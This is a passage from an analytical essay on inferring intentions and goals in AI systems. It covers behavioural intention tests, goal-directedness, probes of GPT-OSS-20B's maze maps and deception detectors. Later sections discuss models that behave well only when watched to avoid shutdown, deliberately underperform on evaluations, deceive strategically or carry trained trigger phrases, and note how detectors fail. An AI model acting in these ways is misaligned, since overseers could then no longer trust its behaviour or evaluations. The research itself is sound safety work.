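When Louis wants both people dead, he would still leave home if only one of the deaths were already certain. A test that considers each death separately would therefore imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by finding the smallest set of outcomes that, if certain, would make another action at least as good. They count every outcome in that set as intended. The set contains only Rufus's death in the first version and both deaths in the second.

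The result depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

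In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine the definition and apply it to AI systems. Their version excludes outcomes that an agent believes it cannot affect. They also turn it into a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing what the agent values. The researcher makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour.

They apply the test to a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the player, the network ignored it and kept running to the right. The network had apparently never been pursuing the coin, although it had collected one in every successful game. Networks trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

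Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get medical help. A learned habit of giving different advice when a message mentions an ambulance would produce the same change, so ruling that out would require testing more variations of the user's message.

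Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make the explosive. But besides making that outcome certain, the added sentence may have led the model to recognise what the instructions were for, or to give more weight to avoiding harm.

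Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent always chooses the best option after any such change and never switches without gaining something. They think GPT-4 comes close enough to this ideal for the test to be useful. The instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein is a reason to doubt this. The test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it turns off the heating if the room will be warm anyway. Representationalists would object that the test leaves out most of what Bratman says an intention does, since the thermostat has no other plans for the intention to constrain.

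The test could still help interpret a decoded signal. Suppose a probe decodes "train" before a model recommends the train to Vienna, and the user then says they have already booked the night train. If the signal was part of an attempt to get the user onto a train, the model should stop arguing for the train and turn to something else, such as what to pack. The signal should also stop making the model more likely to recommend the train. If the signal only tracks the topic of the conversation, it may become stronger, because the user has just mentioned a train.

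### Varying the situation

A single behavioural test seldom settles what someone intends. Friedman and Duede argue that only behaviour across varied situations reveals attitudes. For the same reason, they doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance or a plan from its backup. They want researchers to study behaviour first and then look inside the network.

The argument comes from a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues about neuroscience. Nobody who studied only a single ostrich feather would work out that birds fly. A more detailed example concerns fish that find their way in the dark by sensing disturbances in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that such signals come mostly from other fish trying to communicate, whereas prey disturb only a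 small part of the field. When they applied narrow signals like those from prey, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

A language model's surroundings are mainly a conversation. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They cite experiments in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated opinions and their choices often shifted. A researcher who probed such a model only at the start could have decoded an attitude that changed during the conversation.

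Friedman and Duede also recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. If a model recommends the train to a nervous flyer, this is weak evidence that it intends to get her onto a train, because a model without that intention would probably give the same advice. A more severe test would be to cancel the night train and see whether the model looks for another rail route, even in conversations where most advisers would suggest a flight.

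They accept that results from one situation may not hold in another, and regard this caution as a strength. But it limits what the approach can deliver, because people attribute intentions largely to predict what someone will do in new situations. The fish example is a good argument for studying behaviour first, but not for studying behaviour alone. The researchers used behaviour to choose which signals to try, but they found the filtering mechanism by looking inside the fish.

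### The mouse and the cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads steadily through a maze towards cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

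Suppose the maze contains a black hole instead of cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it turns. Wandering at random is then a perfect strategy for getting there, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals that a system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects this outcome depends on how we model its choices. They concede that a later method by Everitt and colleagues might avoid such problems. It first measures what an agent can do, and then how far the agent uses that ability for a given task.

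The mouse's goal is also unclear. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and walking towards the cheese fits each goal. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and the best move for each depends on what the other is thinking. The calculations soon become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

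An experimenter could answer many of their questions about the mouse, however, by replacing the cheese with another piece, or feeding the mouse first, and seeing what it does. She cannot try every replacement, but the same is true of people. A traveller who intends to go to Vienna may never have considered whether a hotel just outside the city would do.

A measurement can also depend on a choice of description without being subjective. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another moving train, but once we have chosen, the speed is not up to us. Similarly, what the man with the job offers intended is definite once we say which alternative we are comparing. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a claim about a goal means little until the researcher specifies the goal and the alternatives. This is a difficulty for safety research, where researchers often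 worry about goals that nobody has thought to specify.

Probes have the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their activations. Xu and Rivera used networks trained with only sparse feedback as their examples of goal-directedness. If sparse feedback doesn't reliably produce goals, the classifiers have learned to recognise something else.

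### Good behaviour for hidden reasons

Suppose a system behaves well only because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. While they are watching, it will pass every test that a well-meaning system would pass. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason behavioural tests may not be enough to establish that a system is safe.

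An interpretationist can answer that a system's behaviour includes what it would do if nobody were watching. The two systems would then act differently, so they have different intentions, and we can say so without mentioning inner states. This is a good account of what the difference consists in, but it doesn't help anyone find out which system they have, because researchers observe only the situations they have tried. Evidence from inside the network may be their best guide to what the system would do in other situations, even if they think that having an intention is entirely a matter of behaviour. Representationalists also need to observe behaviour, to learn what role an inner state plays. The two sides can therefore agree about most experiments.

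Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about systems that would behave identically in every possible situation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up each reply in an enormous table. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to credit the machine with the same beliefs and intentions as a person who would say the same things, whereas a representationalist can deny that it has any. No behavioural test could settle this dispute. But a table large enough for long conversations could never be built, so we learn more from the example about the theories than about any actual chatbot.

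### Wrong moves and wrong maps

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural and internal evidence in a study of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, some empty and some as full of walls as a maze. It received the whole grid as text, with one token for each square, and moved one step at a time.

The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without walls to 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress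 because keys are useful in games.

A wrong move could mean that the model was not trying to reach the goal, or that it had misread the grid. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded before the model began reasoning about its move. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and a linear one about 39%. The decoded maps placed the goal and the model's own position less than two steps from their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

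On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were correct on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. This share ranged from an average of 37% in the densest mazes to 88% on grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

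This kind of evidence could explain why the woman went to platform 3. If we knew independently that she believed the Vienna train was there, we could conclude that she was trying to catch it. But the evidence from the grids is weaker than the percentages make it look. A wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by luck, so the 57.9% should be compared with a baseline, such as the share of wrong moves that would be right on maps decoded from other grids. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87% on average) better than the decoded map. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced each blurry map to a single position for the goal and one for the model. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but it also gave every move more chances to count as right.

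It is also uncertain whether the model uses the decoded map. When the researchers replaced activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, the model's move did not change. It changed only when they replaced activations at other positions and in all layers at once. The nonlinear probe may have assembled part of the map itself, or the model may use a copy stored elsewhere.

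Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, using a probe that predicted the next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For longer sequences, the probe did better with activations from before the reasoning, getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probe was not solving the maze itself. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a route often continues in the same direction for several steps. The reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode and the longer route harder, so a researcher who recorded only the later activations could underestimate how far ahead the model's activations can predict its moves.

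### Who can label a lie?

On a grid, researchers know where the goal is and can calculate the best move, but with deception they have no such answer to check against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish something. A model that says something false may be mistaken. To train or test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, but the label depends on an intention that nobody can observe directly.

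Researchers have built such detectors anyway. Smith and colleagues list Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who worked on deception probes, among those who have used fictional scenarios that encourage a model to deceive. Such scenarios are common because researchers have struggled to get the ordinary assistant character to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues argue that the resulting labels are ambiguous, because the model may be trying to mislead someone or may have taken the prompt as an instruction to play a deceptive character.

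More recently, *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools. A probe for falsification scored 0.979 on the ranking measure that Cox and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs labelled as falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even a 2% rate would produce many false alarms for an agent that works all day.

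The labels in *AgentDecept* record a judgement that an agent's behaviour amounted to falsification. The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what the agents had done. A signal in GLM therefore cannot be Gemini's intention to deceive. At most, it represents Gemini's behaviour as deceptive, much as a reader might recognise a character's lie. Such a signal could still be useful for monitoring, because a detector can flag suspicious behaviour without identifying the motive.

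Smith and colleagues borrow a classification of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would act differently if she expected something else. A detector for strategic deception is meant to find cases like the poker player's.

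It is hard to tell from a single action whether it was meant to deceive or was just a learned habit. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly not fooled, the learned habit becomes more likely. Researchers have trained language models to behave badly only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or just has a trained reflex. If a detector was trained on reflexes, its success on them doesn't show whether it would detect strategic deception.

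Language models are easier to test than dogs in one respect, because researchers can run the same model in many slightly different situations. They can vary the model's evidence about what its listener believes and see whether it changes its story. In some cases, this may produce trustworthy labels for training a detector. But those labels come from cases where the model's behaviour eventually shows what it was doing, and a detector is most useful when behaviour doesn't show this. Researchers would have to hope that a detector trained on the first kind of case also works on the second.

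Some researchers try to avoid the problem by detecting lies instead, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. This requires knowing what the model believes, but not the purpose of its statements. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may therefore be sincere both times.

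### Underperformance and suspected tests

Behavioural evidence is especially hard to interpret when a model may be holding back effort or may suspect a test. Smith and colleagues mention the risk that a model will deliberately do badly in an evaluation because it reasons that a poor result makes its deployment more likely. But poor work can have other causes, so a model that completed fewer coding tasks when researchers presented them as safety research rather than capabilities research might not be doing badly on purpose.

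Because the tasks are the same, the comparison would be good evidence that the model's performance depends on how the work is described. We still wouldn't know whether the model intends to do worse. It may be trying to hold the research back, or it may have acquired a reluctance that leads to poor work on certain subjects, as a person may do a distasteful task badly without meaning to.

The test that Ward and colleagues propose could help. Researchers could tell the model that the project will go ahead with another team's code, whatever the model writes. If the model had been trying to stop the project, it would then have less reason to do poor work, whereas a general reluctance should remain. Researchers would need to try several versions of this message, because the explosives example shows that an added sentence can change more than they intended.

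A model's written reasoning may also provide evidence of what it was trying to do, and researchers can use it to label examples of deception. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models of 2025, but warn that they may not remain a complete solution. The labels would be little help with a model that could work out a deception without writing any of it down.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. But it can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Researchers could normally check by comparing the model's behaviour in cases where it did and did not suspect a test. If it almost always suspected one, they would have few cases without that suspicion, and those might differ in other ways too. Researchers could instead look for an internal signal of the suspicion, weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They would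 then have to show that they had changed only the suspicion, and not also the model's understanding of its task.
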